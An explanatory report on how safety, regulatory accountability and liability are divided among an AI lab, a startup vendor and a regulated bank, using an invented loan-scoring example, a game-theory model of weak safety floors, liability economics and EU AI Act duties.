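# Who Is Responsible for Safety When Regulated Firms Buy AI Models from Startups

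## The parties, the product and the safety tasks to be divided

Banks, insurers, hospitals and manufacturers that use artificial intelligence (AI) often buy it from other companies instead of building it themselves. They buy a model, a computer program that learned its behaviour from data, usually packaged with software that fits it to one kind of work. Three companies are typically involved. The *buyer* is the established, regulated firm that uses the model or builds it into its own product. The *vendor* is the small specialised company that builds or adapts the model and sells it to the buyer. The *upstream supplier*, often a large AI laboratory such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, makes the general-purpose model on which the vendor builds. If the finished product wrongly refuses someone a loan or misses a tumour on a scan, all three companies have contributed to it, and it may be hard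 to tell which should have caught the fault, which must explain it to a regulator, and which must pay.

Real supply chains have more links. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) divides the supply of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, into five layers: computing chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models, and applications. The Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, calls a company further up the chain than a bank's direct supplier an "nth-party" provider. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, searched public documents and found links among about 9,700 organisations. Their map is densest around the 36 large model makers from which the search started, so it probably misses many small vendors.

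### Why regulated firms buy

Most firms could not build their own large AI model. A bank, for example, would need computing power, data and engineers that it cannot easily afford or hire. The Financial Stability Board concluded that financial firms often have to choose between using someone else's model and having no generative AI at all. Much of the remaining reason to buy is specialisation. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) describe how AI developers first outsourced the collection and labelling of data, then parts of the training. After 2022, general-purpose models let businesses skip the most expensive stage, but made them dependent on whoever made the model. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues see this specialisation as a sign of a healthy industry, since it lowers costs and lets each company get good at one thing.

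The Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that third-party products made up a third of all AI uses in British finance. The share was 17% in 2022, and it is likely to rise further as models grow more complex and outsourcing gets cheaper, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), and found that 63% of the firms ran internal work on outside general-purpose models. That figure includes firms that deal directly with a laboratory rather than through a startup. Capgemini, a consultancy that sells such services, found that two-thirds of its respondents in banking and insurance worked with outside partners for AI expertise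 and cloud platforms, as Computer Weekly reported in *Two-thirds of finance firms use suppliers for AI agent development*.

Small banks have the least choice. Ni (2026), in *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI*, described community banks relying on vendors to keep up, and executives asking for regulatory standards to match the added risk. Many American banks run on systems from a few big technology suppliers. Among these, Fiserv has chosen OpenAI, FIS has chosen Anthropic and Jack Henry has chosen Google, according to Pape (2026), in *Jack Henry is using Google AI to defend 7,400 institutions*. These suppliers are large companies with their own lawyers and test teams, and a startup in the same position is a harder case.

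### The bank and the startup

In an invented example, a regional bank that lends to households and small businesses buys a tool for scoring loan applications from a startup with thirty employees. The tool reads the application form and a year of account statements, then returns a score for how likely the applicant is to repay, with a few lines of reasons. A loan officer sees the score and makes the decision. The startup built the tool by fine-tuning a large laboratory's general-purpose language model on 200,000 old loan files from three other lenders. Most of those lenders' customers drew a salary, whereas many of this bank's customers earn irregular income from fishing, farming or seasonal tourist work.

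*Fine-tuning* is the further training of an existing model on narrower data to fit it to a task. It adjusts the many internal numbers that determine the model's behaviour, which the laboratory set during the first, expensive round of training. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), the upstream supplier provides the base model and sells the computing power for fine-tuning, while the downstream firm brings specialist data and expertise. Hopkins and colleagues compare the result to a blended soup rather than Lego bricks, because nobody can easily tell from the finished model which contribution produced a given behaviour. If the tool marks down applicants with seasonal income, the cause could lie in the laboratory's data, in the loan files, or in the way the two combined.

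The example is plausible. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 54% of financial firms were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling. The arrangement is also not limited to banks. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes a developer that builds another company's voice-recognition model into a tool for reading lung X-rays and sells the tool to hospitals.

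The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes providers from deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The startup would ordinarily be the provider of the scoring tool and the bank its deployer, though the Act's legal tests can move a company from one role to the other. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) treats the laboratory separately, as the provider of a general-purpose model. Other writers use these terms differently, which causes much confusion. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls a company in the startup's position the "deployer" and one in the bank's position the "user".

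### Eight tasks and who could do them

Making the scoring tool safe involves at least eight tasks. To do any of them well, a party needs to know what might go wrong, have access to what is being tested, and have money for staff and computing time. For the bank's tool, these are divided roughly as follows.

| Task | What it involves here | Knowledge | Access | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Checking training data | Looking for errors, gaps and bias in the laboratory's data and in the loan files | Laboratory for its own data, startup for the loan files | The same two, each for its own part | Laboratory; the startup has little |
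| 2. Testing the base model | Probing the general-purpose model before anyone adapts it | Laboratory | Laboratory in full, startup from outside | Laboratory |
| 3. Testing the fine-tuned model | Comparing scores with actual repayment, group by group | Startup | Startup; also the laboratory if it hosts the model | Laboratory and bank |
| 4. Local validation | Testing the tool on the bank's own data, users and working conditions | Bank for its customers, startup for the tool's weak points | Bank | Bank |
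| 5. Testing with staff | Watching whether loan officers question a bad score or wave it through | Bank | Bank | Bank |
| 6. Monitoring | Following scores and repayments after launch | Bank for outcomes, startup for the tool's behaviour | Bank for repayments, startup for technical logs | Bank |
| 7. Handling updates | Retesting whenever the laboratory or the startup changes something | Laboratory for what changed, startup for what may break | Laboratory for the base model, startup for the tool | Laboratory and bank |
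| 8. Reporting incidents | Telling the authorities, and whoever can fix the fault | Bank for single complaints, startup for patterns across its customers | Bank for case files, startup and laboratory for the repair | Laboratory and bank |

Only testing the base model and testing with staff are each almost wholly one party's responsibility. Even a thorough laboratory cannot complete the safety work early, because some risks appear only once a model is used in a particular product and setting, as *Regulating AI Agents* points out for AI systems that act on their own. According to the same paper, however, stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data works better at the laboratory than through safeguards that every downstream company has to devise for itself.

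The bank can afford a proper check of the training data but has no way to carry one out, because the loan files belong to other lenders and the startup may have promised to keep them confidential. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that companies in such chains often disclose little about what they depend on. Reed and colleagues add that a supplier may not know it has created a risk, and that a risk may come from the interaction of several companies' work and stay hidden until someone uses the product. The seasonal-income fault fits this description, since the tool may have worked perfectly for the three lenders whose files were used to train it.

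Money is the main obstacle to testing the fine-tuned model. The startup knows what it changed and can run tests at any time, but its thirty staff also have to write, sell and support the software. Reed and colleagues observe that the companies in the middle are often smaller and less technically capable than the laboratories, yet they fit the model to the settings where harm occurs. Brown warns that some small suppliers will lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. The buyer could pay for testing in principle, but 53% of the financial firms that responded to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance spent less than $100,000 a year on AI in total, and that budget would also have to cover testing. Testing elsewhere does not make up for this. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, find that evaluators mostly examine the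 general-purpose model alone or the finished application as a black box, so they overlook how the parts in between affect one another. Each of those parts is visible mainly to the company that manages it.

In local validation, by contrast, the bank holds the evidence that would expose the fault, because it has records of past applicants with irregular income and whether they repaid. The startup knows which inputs cause the tool to make errors, but it may never see those records. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 41% of vendors said that restrictions on data sharing hampered their work with clients. About half rated their clients as having little or no expertise in the tools that help explain a model's output. A bank without that expertise can establish that a score is wrong but may be unable to explain why.

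The bank has data that could help it check the model for bias, but it may not use it. It can see which borrowers repay, though only months or years after the decision, and could compare that record with the scores for each group of customers. Of the 263 financial firms that answered the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's question about bias monitoring, 65% did not monitor their AI models for bias.

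Suppliers and buyers need to inform each other, because updates start at the top of the supply chain and incidents start at the bottom. Hopkins and colleagues warn that a change to an upstream model can break the products built on it, and that the downstream company may be unable to undo the effect. Suppose the laboratory retires the version that the startup fine-tuned. The startup must fine-tune the new one and test again, at its own expense and on a date it did not choose. If nobody tells the bank, it notices only that approvals among fishing families have dropped. The bank then has to reach someone who can act on the problem, which is why Brown argues that buyers need both information from suppliers and a channel for reporting problems to the supplier best placed to fix them.

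### Three meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the bank refuses a fisherman a loan because the tool treated his uneven income as a sign of trouble. Responsibility for this may mean *doing a task*, *answering to a regulator* or *paying for harm*. The startup could have tested for this problem, since it knew that its loan files came mostly from salaried borrowers. A banking supervisor, however, will question the bank. If the issue is who pays, the fisherman cares mainly about who has the money and whether the law lets him claim it.

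People who argue about AI accountability often confuse different meanings of the term. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked who should bear primary accountability for AI-related harm. Among regulators, 38% named the regulated financial firm, compared with 18% of the firms themselves and 16% of vendors. Only 9% of regulators chose some form of shared or joint accountability, compared with 22% of firms and 24% of vendors. Many in every group wanted to decide case by case, and hardly anyone, including vendors, chose direct vendor liability. The wording of the question may explain some of the gap between regulators and the other groups. "Accountability for harm" can mean answering to the supervisor or compensating the customer, and a regulator with authority over only the financial firm has reason to assume the first meaning.

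There is still a real dispute over who should answer to regulators. McKenzie (2026), in the opinion piece *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, complains that banks are becoming accountable for systems they did not design and cannot see into. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes a similar legal argument, that owning the deployed system does not by itself make a company responsible for layers it cannot control. But the bank chose the tool and chose to lend on its scores, and a supervisor gets an answer sooner by questioning one firm than three. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm as the main answerable party and extend some duties to the others according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented. That seems more workable, since the supervisor would still have a clear firm to contact.

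Separate rules determine who pays. Suppose a court values the fisherman's loss at €20,000 and blames the bank and the startup equally. Under what the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance calls shared liability, each owes only its share, €10,000. Under joint liability, he can claim the full €20,000 from either, and will presumably choose the bank. The bank may then have *recourse*, a right to recover some or all of what it paid from another party in the chain. Its contract may also contain an *indemnity*, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses from specified claims. Both are worth only what the other party can pay. If 300 applicants claimed the same loss from the bank on the same grounds and won, it would pay €6 million and then seek €3 million from a startup of thirty people, which might not have the money.

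## What theory predicts about divided responsibility

When several people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible for it. Political theorists call this the problem of *many hands*. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996, because groups of people write software and often include parts that others wrote. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that the problem has since changed, because the contributors are now separate companies that each keep control of their own part and supply it to the others as an online service. For example, if the laboratory hosts the model behind the loan-scoring tool, the startup sends data to the laboratory's computers and gets an answer back, but never receives a copy of the model.

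Each company can see only part of such a chain, and Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of its view the *accountability horizon*. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, may know whom those firms deal with, and knows little about anyone further away. The bank knows the startup and perhaps the name of the laboratory, but probably not who labelled the laboratory's training data. The laboratory may know that the startup works in finance without knowing that the tool will score fishing families. Confidentiality further limits what companies know about each other, and Reed and colleagues think it is the most likely reason suppliers do not pass on what they know about risks.

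Each company sees only part of the AI supply chain, which makes it hard to follow any rule that tells a company to assess the risks of its AI. A proper assessment needs facts about how the developers made the model and how people use it. In many chains nobody has both, so Cobbe and colleagues doubt that risk management is the right approach to such systems at all. Passing good test results down the chain is of limited help, because each company may have tested its part against different threats, and a statistical guarantee for each part may not hold for the whole system. Cobbe and colleagues suggest, among other things, making AI suppliers ask customers who they are and what they intend to do, as banks do when someone opens an account. They concede that this might let suppliers see only a step or two further along the chain.

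People inside these companies seem to define their responsibilities just as narrowly. Widder and Nafus interviewed engineers for a 2023 study. As Cen and colleagues summarise it, people take responsibility for the components they control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain, because the work is divided into modules. In the bank's case, an engineer at the laboratory would vouch for the base model and one at the startup would vouch for the fine-tuning, but it might not occur to either of them that the tool has trouble with seasonal income.

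*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which every participant can plausibly blame another and few keep records good enough to settle the matter. *No One to Blame* (2026) sorts the conditions that defeat accountability into nine categories. It lists gaps between organisations separately from the opacity of AI systems and the difficulty of tracing a harm to its cause. On that view, even if anyone could inspect a model, it would still be unclear who should have done so. *What's my role?* (2024), which deals with safety-critical systems, cites the political theorist Dennis Thompson's remedy of creating separate bodies with a duty of oversight and giving conflicting responsibilities to different entities. For the scoring tool, that could mean having it tested by people who do not report to those selling it.

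### A game between the laboratory and the startup

None of this work predicts what the other companies will do once a regulator orders one of them to make the product safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study that question with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will choose. Their game has a *generalist*, which makes a general-purpose model, and a *domain specialist*, which adapts it to one field. In the running example these are the laboratory and the startup. They move in a fixed order:

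1. The regulator announces a *safety floor*, a minimum level of safety, for the laboratory, the startup or both.
2. The laboratory brings the model to some safety level *a*, or abstains.
3. The startup raises safety to a final level *b*, or abstains.
4. The product earns revenue, which the two companies share in a set proportion. If either abstained, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, both companies invest only in safety. Revenue is proportional to the final level of safety, *b*. Each company's cost is proportional to the square of the safety it contributes, so each further improvement costs more than the last. If the laboratory contributes *a* and receives a share δ of revenue, it earns δ*rb* − *c*₀*a*², and the startup earns (1 − δ)*rb* − *c*₁(*b* − *a*)². Here *r* is the revenue per unit of safety, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how expensive safety is for the laboratory and the startup.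 If *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the companies split revenue evenly, the laboratory earns *b*/2 − *a*² and the startup earns *b*/2 − (*b* − *a*)².

Solving such a game starts with the last move. With no rule in force, the startup gains half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety it adds and pays the square of what it adds, so it does best by adding 0.25. The laboratory foresees this, and its own best choice is also 0.25. The product's total safety is therefore 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875.

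Now suppose the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.49 for the startup alone, just below the product's current level of 0.50. The laboratory can now invest nothing, leaving the startup to reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market. Reaching it costs the startup 0.2401 and earns it 0.245, so it stays, with almost no profit. The laboratory earns 0.245 without investing, up from 0.1875. Final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

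The floor makes this possible because it guarantees that the startup will make up the shortfall. Without it, if the laboratory invested nothing, the startup would add only its usual 0.25, and the laboratory would earn only 0.125.

A drop of 0.01 is trivial, but a lower floor can reduce safety by more. The laboratory prefers to invest nothing when half the floor exceeds 0.1875, which happens at any floor above 0.375. A floor of 0.38 therefore results in safety of 0.38, almost a quarter below the unregulated level. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, and one above 0.50 raises safety. But if a floor above 0.50 applies only to the startup, the laboratory can contribute just enough to keep the startup from quitting, which reduces the startup's profit to zero.

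The table compares four regimes, all with revenue split evenly.

| Rule | Laboratory contributes | Startup adds | Final safety | Laboratory earns | Startup earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the startup | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Floor of 0.50 on the laboratory | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Floors of 0.50 on the laboratory and 1.00 on the startup | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

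With suitable floors on both companies, the product is twice as safe as with no rule, and both earn more. A voluntary agreement would not achieve this because the startup would gain by breaking it. Suppose they agreed to contribute 0.50 each. Once the laboratory had spent its share, the startup could add only 0.25 and earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25, leaving the laboratory with 0.125. The laboratory would expect this, so it would not invest. Laufer and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. They call regulation a *commitment device* because it assures each company that the other will do its part. They add that this might explain why some firms openly ask for regulation.

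The laboratory's floor has to be substantial. If the regulator required 0.05 from the laboratory and 0.45 from the startup, both would do the minimum and safety would again fall below 0.50. In this example, a laboratory floor of 0.25 is enough to prevent this, and it is no more than the laboratory would have contributed anyway.

The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues proved that, in the safety-only game, some weak floor on the specialist backfires under any division of revenue that gives both companies a share. In a revised version, they let the companies invest in performance as well, and proved the same for every game with squared costs in which both companies would invest in both safety and performance without a floor. When they also let the companies bargain over the split after learning the rule, backfiring still occurred across 49,686 simulated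 games and three standard ways of reaching a bargain. The revenue split does affect how many floors backfire. In the example above, floors between 0.375 and 0.50 backfire, but if the laboratory took a fifth of the revenue instead of half, only floors between 0.45 and 0.50 would.

### How well the game fits a startup and a bank

The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences later published the paper, and Laufer explained it for a general audience in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* Laufer's analogy there is a food-safety law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks. Laufer also warns that the model does not measure the effects of any existing law or show whether policymakers should use audits, liability or taxes. How well it applies to the bank's scoring tool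 depends on several assumptions.

One of the model's assumptions is that a single laboratory deals with a single specialist. A real laboratory has thousands of business customers, and it would probably not redesign its model because one consumer lending startup had to meet a new standard, though it might if the same kind of rule covered most of its customers at once. Laufer and colleagues leave competition among specialists, and among laboratories, to later work.

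In the game, both companies must also earn more from a safer product, because otherwise there would be no voluntary effort for a rule to displace. AI suppliers typically bill by use, according to Cobbe and colleagues, so the laboratory's income from the scoring tool depends on how many applications the bank runs through it. Safety affects that income only if the bank uses a safer tool more. It probably does, since banks have reasons to avoid tools that get them into trouble, but this link is looser than the fixed share in the model.

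A more doubtful assumption is that one company's safety work can replace the other's. In the game, 0.49 from the startup alone is as good as 0.25 from the laboratory plus 0.24 from the startup. In practice, only the laboratory can check its own training data. If it cut back there, the startup could not fill the gap, and the final product might be worse than the game predicts. The game also assumes that a specialist never makes a model less safe, though Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that fine-tuning for performance can do so.

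The game assumes that everyone can see how safe the product is and that everyone obeys the safety floor. The accountability horizon makes the first assumption unlikely to hold. Cobbe and colleagues raised a concern that bears on the second when they examined an early draft of the EU AI Act. They worried that rules aimed at companies far from a model's production would tempt those companies to claim assurance they could not give. A startup that filed a reassuring report would satisfy the regulator without making the product any safer, and the laboratory would still reduce its own safety effort.

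Finally, the game has no buyer. Regulators supervise the bank more closely than anyone else in the chain, so the same reasoning may apply to the startup, which would do less because it expects the bank's own validation team to catch what it missed. This seems the most realistic version for a startup selling to a large regulated firm. But unlike the specialist in the game, the bank can make safety work a condition of the purchase and buy elsewhere if the startup refuses. The game is best read as a warning about the direction in which a one-sided rule pushes the other companies, not as an estimate of how far they will move.

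### Which party should bear the loss

Like regulation, liability can make companies take care, because a company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. Lawyers and economists often start from legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea of the *cheapest cost avoider*. On this view, the law should place the loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost, because that party will then take the precaution whenever it is worth taking.

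For the scoring tool, the party that can address a fault most cheaply depends on the fault. It is the bank for discovering that the tool marks down seasonal earners, the startup for finding errors in its loan files, and the laboratory for repairing a bias in the base model. A court would have to know which fault caused the harm before it could choose among them. In Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, a reviewer of Cobbe and colleagues' paper warns that identifying the fault may be impossible, but suggests that older legal tools for harms caused by several parties, including joint liability, could still serve as models.

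The risk of many accidents depends on what two parties do. Steven Shavell, a Harvard economist of law, calls these "bilateral" accidents and treats them separately in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*. The startup can test its tool and the bank can train its loan officers to question odd scores, and each precaution lowers the risk further. If the startup had to pay for all harm, the bank would have no financial reason to train anyone. Splitting the loss between them does not solve this. Suppose training costs €60,000 and prevents €100,000 of expected harm. A bank that bears half the loss would save only €50,000, so it would skip the training even though it is worth the cost.

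A *negligence* rule can avoid this trap. It makes a company pay for harm only if the company took less care than the court's standard demands, whereas *strict liability* makes a company pay for harm it caused however careful it was. If courts expect both testing and training, each company can avoid paying by doing its part, so each has a reason to do it. The rule works only if courts know what each company should have done and can find out whether it did. That is hard in a chain where the companies themselves cannot see each other's work.

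### A test that is worth buying

All this assumes that the company at fault can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses parties that cannot. A party is *judgment-proof* if the damages it owes exceed its assets and any insurance. It then has less to lose than the harm it might cause, so it takes too little care.

Invented figures can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose a fault in the scoring tool could lead the bank to refuse 2,000 creditworthy applicants, each of whom would lose €20,000, for a total harm of €40 million. Without further testing, the chance of this is 3%. A thorough test costs €400,000 and cuts the chance to 1%. Expected harm, the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, falls from €1.2 million to €400,000. The test reduces expected harm by €800,000, twice its cost, so somebody should run it.

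If the harm occurs and a court holds the startup liable, the startup loses its entire €3 million in assets and closes. The test lowers the chance of that by two percentage points, which saves the startup an expected €60,000. The test costs €400,000, so the startup will not run it, even if its managers are certain that a court would find against them.

Under strict liability, the test pays for itself only if the startup has at least €20 million in assets, because 2% of €20 million is €400,000. Under negligence, that threshold falls to about €13.3 million if courts treat the test as part of due care, because a startup that runs it then escapes liability and avoids the whole 3% chance of losing everything. This illustrates Shavell's result that negligence gets adequate care from some companies too poor for strict liability to be effective, but also fails below some level of wealth.

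Later writers dispute how general that ranking is. Shavell's analysis treats care as effort that costs no money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care does cost money, strict liability produces more of it than negligence. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, also conclude that negligence can lead to less care. A safety test costs money, so a legislator should not take the advantage of negligence for granted. For this startup the choice hardly matters, because negligence raises the value of the test from €60,000 to €90,000, which is still far below its price.

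Shavell (2005) showed that judgment-proof parties, whose assets are too small to cover the harm they might cause, engage in risky activities too often as well as taking too little care. Suppose the startup would earn €500,000 by selling the untested tool. The expected harm to applicants is €1.2 million, but the startup's own expected liability is only 3% of €3 million, or €90,000, so it goes ahead. One remedy Shavell examined is a minimum asset requirement, which keeps out anyone who could not pay. A threshold of €20 million would prevent the sale in this example, but it would also exclude nearly every company with thirty employees, including those whose tools are safe.

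The bank could also fund the test. If it is liable for the €37 million that the startup cannot pay, the test saves it 2% of that sum, or €740,000. It should therefore be willing to pay €400,000 for the test, either directly or through a higher price for the tool. The startup, which knows the model, can still run the test with the bank's money, so nobody needs to decide in advance which company is better at testing.

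This depends on whether the bank can verify that the startup ran the test. A startup that took the €400,000 and skipped the work would keep the money and add only €60,000 to its expected liability. If the bank cannot check, paying makes sense only if it puts the chance of an honest test above roughly 54% (€400,000 divided by €740,000). To check, the bank could hold back some past applications with known outcomes and ask the startup to score them, or it could hire an independent tester. Either would be worthwhile if it cost less than €340,000.

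The bank's incentive also shrinks if victims do not sue, and applicants seldom learn why a lender refused them. If only half of the victims claimed, the total bill would be €20 million, with the startup paying €3 million and the bank €17 million. The test would then save the bank €340,000, which is less than it costs, and neither company would want it.

A *liability cap*, a contractual limit on what one party can recover from the other, affects the startup much as having few assets does. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan place both in the same class of constraint, in which the company pays for harm only up to a limit. Suppose the contract caps the startup's liability at €250,000 and no applicant sues the startup directly. The test is then worth 2% of €250,000, or €5,000, to the startup. The next table shows what each party would save.

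| Who bears the loss | Most it can lose | What the test saves it | Is a €400,000 test worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parties and applicants together | €40 million | €800,000 | Yes |
| Startup, limited by its assets | €3 million | €60,000 | No |
| Startup, limited by the cap | €250,000 | €5,000 | No |
| Bank, if the startup pays €3 million | €37 million | €740,000 | Yes |
| Bank, if the cap applies | €39.75 million | €795,000 | Yes |

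The cap leaves the total saving at €800,000 and moves nearly all of it to the bank. The tool can still be as safe as before if the bank is liable for the rest and acts on that liability. But the cap removes most of the startup's remaining reason to do honest work when nobody is looking, because skipping a test that the bank has paid for now adds €5,000 to the startup's expected liability instead of €60,000. A bank that accepts a low cap therefore needs to check the startup's work more carefully.

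The calculation changes again when the startup has several customers. If the same €40 million of possible harm were spread evenly over five small banks, each would be liable for €7.4 million after the startup's assets ran out, and the test would save each bank €148,000. No single bank would pay €400,000 for that, and each might hope that another would. If the startup ran the test once and split the cost evenly among the five banks, each would pay €80,000.

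## What the EU AI Act assigns to each party

In the European Union, the AI Act will require safety tests for *high-risk AI systems*. Some systems are high-risk because they serve one of the sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of credit scoring that denies people a loan. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that the EU laws listed in Annex I require an outside body to check before sale. Many medical devices belong to this group.

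The bank's scoring tool is high-risk even though a loan officer makes the decision. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare a human decision, but never one that profiles individuals, as credit scoring does. The Annex III entry covers natural persons, so it applies when a fisherman borrows in his own name but not when a company he owns borrows.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It moved the starting date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

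### What the provider and the deployer must do

The provider has more duties than the deployer. It must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use training data that represent the people concerned, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. It must also write instructions for deployers, design the system so that people can oversee it, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and security. Before selling the system, it must carry out a *conformity assessment*, a formal check against these requirements. For credit scoring, the provider does this check without an outside inspector. After the sale, it must monitor the system and report serious incidents to the authorities.

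The bank's duties as deployer, mostly in Article 26, concern how it uses the tool. It must follow the startup's instructions, assign oversight to competent staff, make sure any input data it controls are relevant and representative, monitor the tool, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool on them. If the bank refuses someone a loan, that person can ask it to explain what part the score played.

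The table compares these duties with the eight safety tasks in the bank example, with the startup as the provider. The laboratory has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

| Task | Startup | Bank | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Checking training data | Must check the loan files for gaps and bias | Must check the inputs it controls | Must publish a summary of its training content |
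| 2. Testing the base model | No direct duty | No duty | Must document its tests, and do more if the model poses "systemic risk" |
| 3. Testing the fine-tuned model | Must test before sale | No duty | No direct duty |
| 4. Local validation | Must allow for the setting in which it intends the tool to work | No explicit duty to test | No duty |
| 5. Testing with staff | Must make oversight possible | Must assign competent staff | No duty |
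| 6. Monitoring | Must collect and analyse performance data | Must monitor use and warn the startup of risks | No direct duty |
| 7. Handling updates | Must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial change | Must do so if it makes the change itself | Must keep its documentation current |
| 8. Reporting incidents | Must report serious incidents to the authorities | Must tell the startup at once, then the authorities | Must report if the model poses "systemic risk" |

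The Act is weakest on local validation, the task most likely to expose the seasonal-income fault. The startup must use data that fit the tool's intended setting, but the startup also describes that setting. If the instructions limit the tool to salaried borrowers, a bank that uses it to score fishing families is not following them. If the instructions offer the tool for consumer lending in general, the startup should have tested it on irregular incomes. Either way, the Act does not require the bank to compare scores with its own repayment records before it starts lending.

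The bank's nearest equivalent to such a duty is the fundamental rights impact assessment that Article 27 requires of deployers of credit-scoring systems. Before first use, the bank must describe whom the tool may affect, what harm it could do them and how staff will oversee it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027, and that deployers will have to notify the authorities of their results. A careful bank might notice the fishing families while writing the assessment, but Article 27 does not require it to test the tool.

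Firms that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large firms and the lower for small ones, so a startup with €4 million in yearly sales would risk at most €120,000. That is well under the €400,000 that a thorough test cost in the earlier example. The authorities can also take a tool off the market, which is probably the stronger threat to a company with one product.

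### How another company becomes the provider

A company's role depends on what it does, so it can become a provider without meaning to. The European Commission's *Article 25* page carries the amended text, under which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three ways:

- *Rebranding*: it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use.
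- *Substantial modification*: it changes such a system substantially, and the system remains high-risk.
- *Change of purpose*: it gives a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), Schnurr (2026) applies this test to a retailer that buys a tool for screening job applicants. If the retailer starts using the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial. It is less clear whether retraining the tool on the latest year of applications, or lowering the shortlist cut-off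 in the vendor's settings menu, would count, though either could change who gets an interview.

The bank faces this uncertainty if it tries to fix the seasonal-income fault, because retraining the tool on its own records of fishing and farming borrowers might make it the provider, with the full list of duties. It keeps the lighter duties of a deployer if it leaves the fault alone, which gives it a perverse incentive not to fix it. The startup can remove this incentive by planning for local retraining in its conformity assessment. Schnurr points out that the original provider chooses how much that assessment covers, and so influences who must repeat it later.

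Some risky changes may not count as substantial modifications. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital feeds one vendor's surgical risk score into a second vendor's alarm for patients who deteriorate after an operation. The first vendor recalibrates its score on data from newer patients, under a plan it declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarm may now receive scores outside the range its vendor tested, and may work less well even though nobody has changed it.

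Once a new company becomes the provider, Article 25(2) releases the original provider from that role for the system in question but obliges it to help its successor. The original Act described this help only in general terms. The amended version adds that, where relevant, the original provider must:

- supply technical documentation sufficient for assessing compliance;
- tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes;
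- give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

If the bank became the provider, the startup would have to disclose any weakness it knew of in how the model handles irregular incomes, but it would not have to look for one.

The original provider can opt out of these obligations by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This exemption makes sense only for systems that are not already high-risk. The maker of a general office assistant could rely on it, but the startup could hardly do so because its tool scores loan applicants from the outset.

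The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) partly addresses how clearly a supplier must exclude high-risk uses. Under the draft, an exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the supplier's examples or sales materials promote those uses. A tool would itself count as high-risk if its supplier presents it as broadly applicable without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts.

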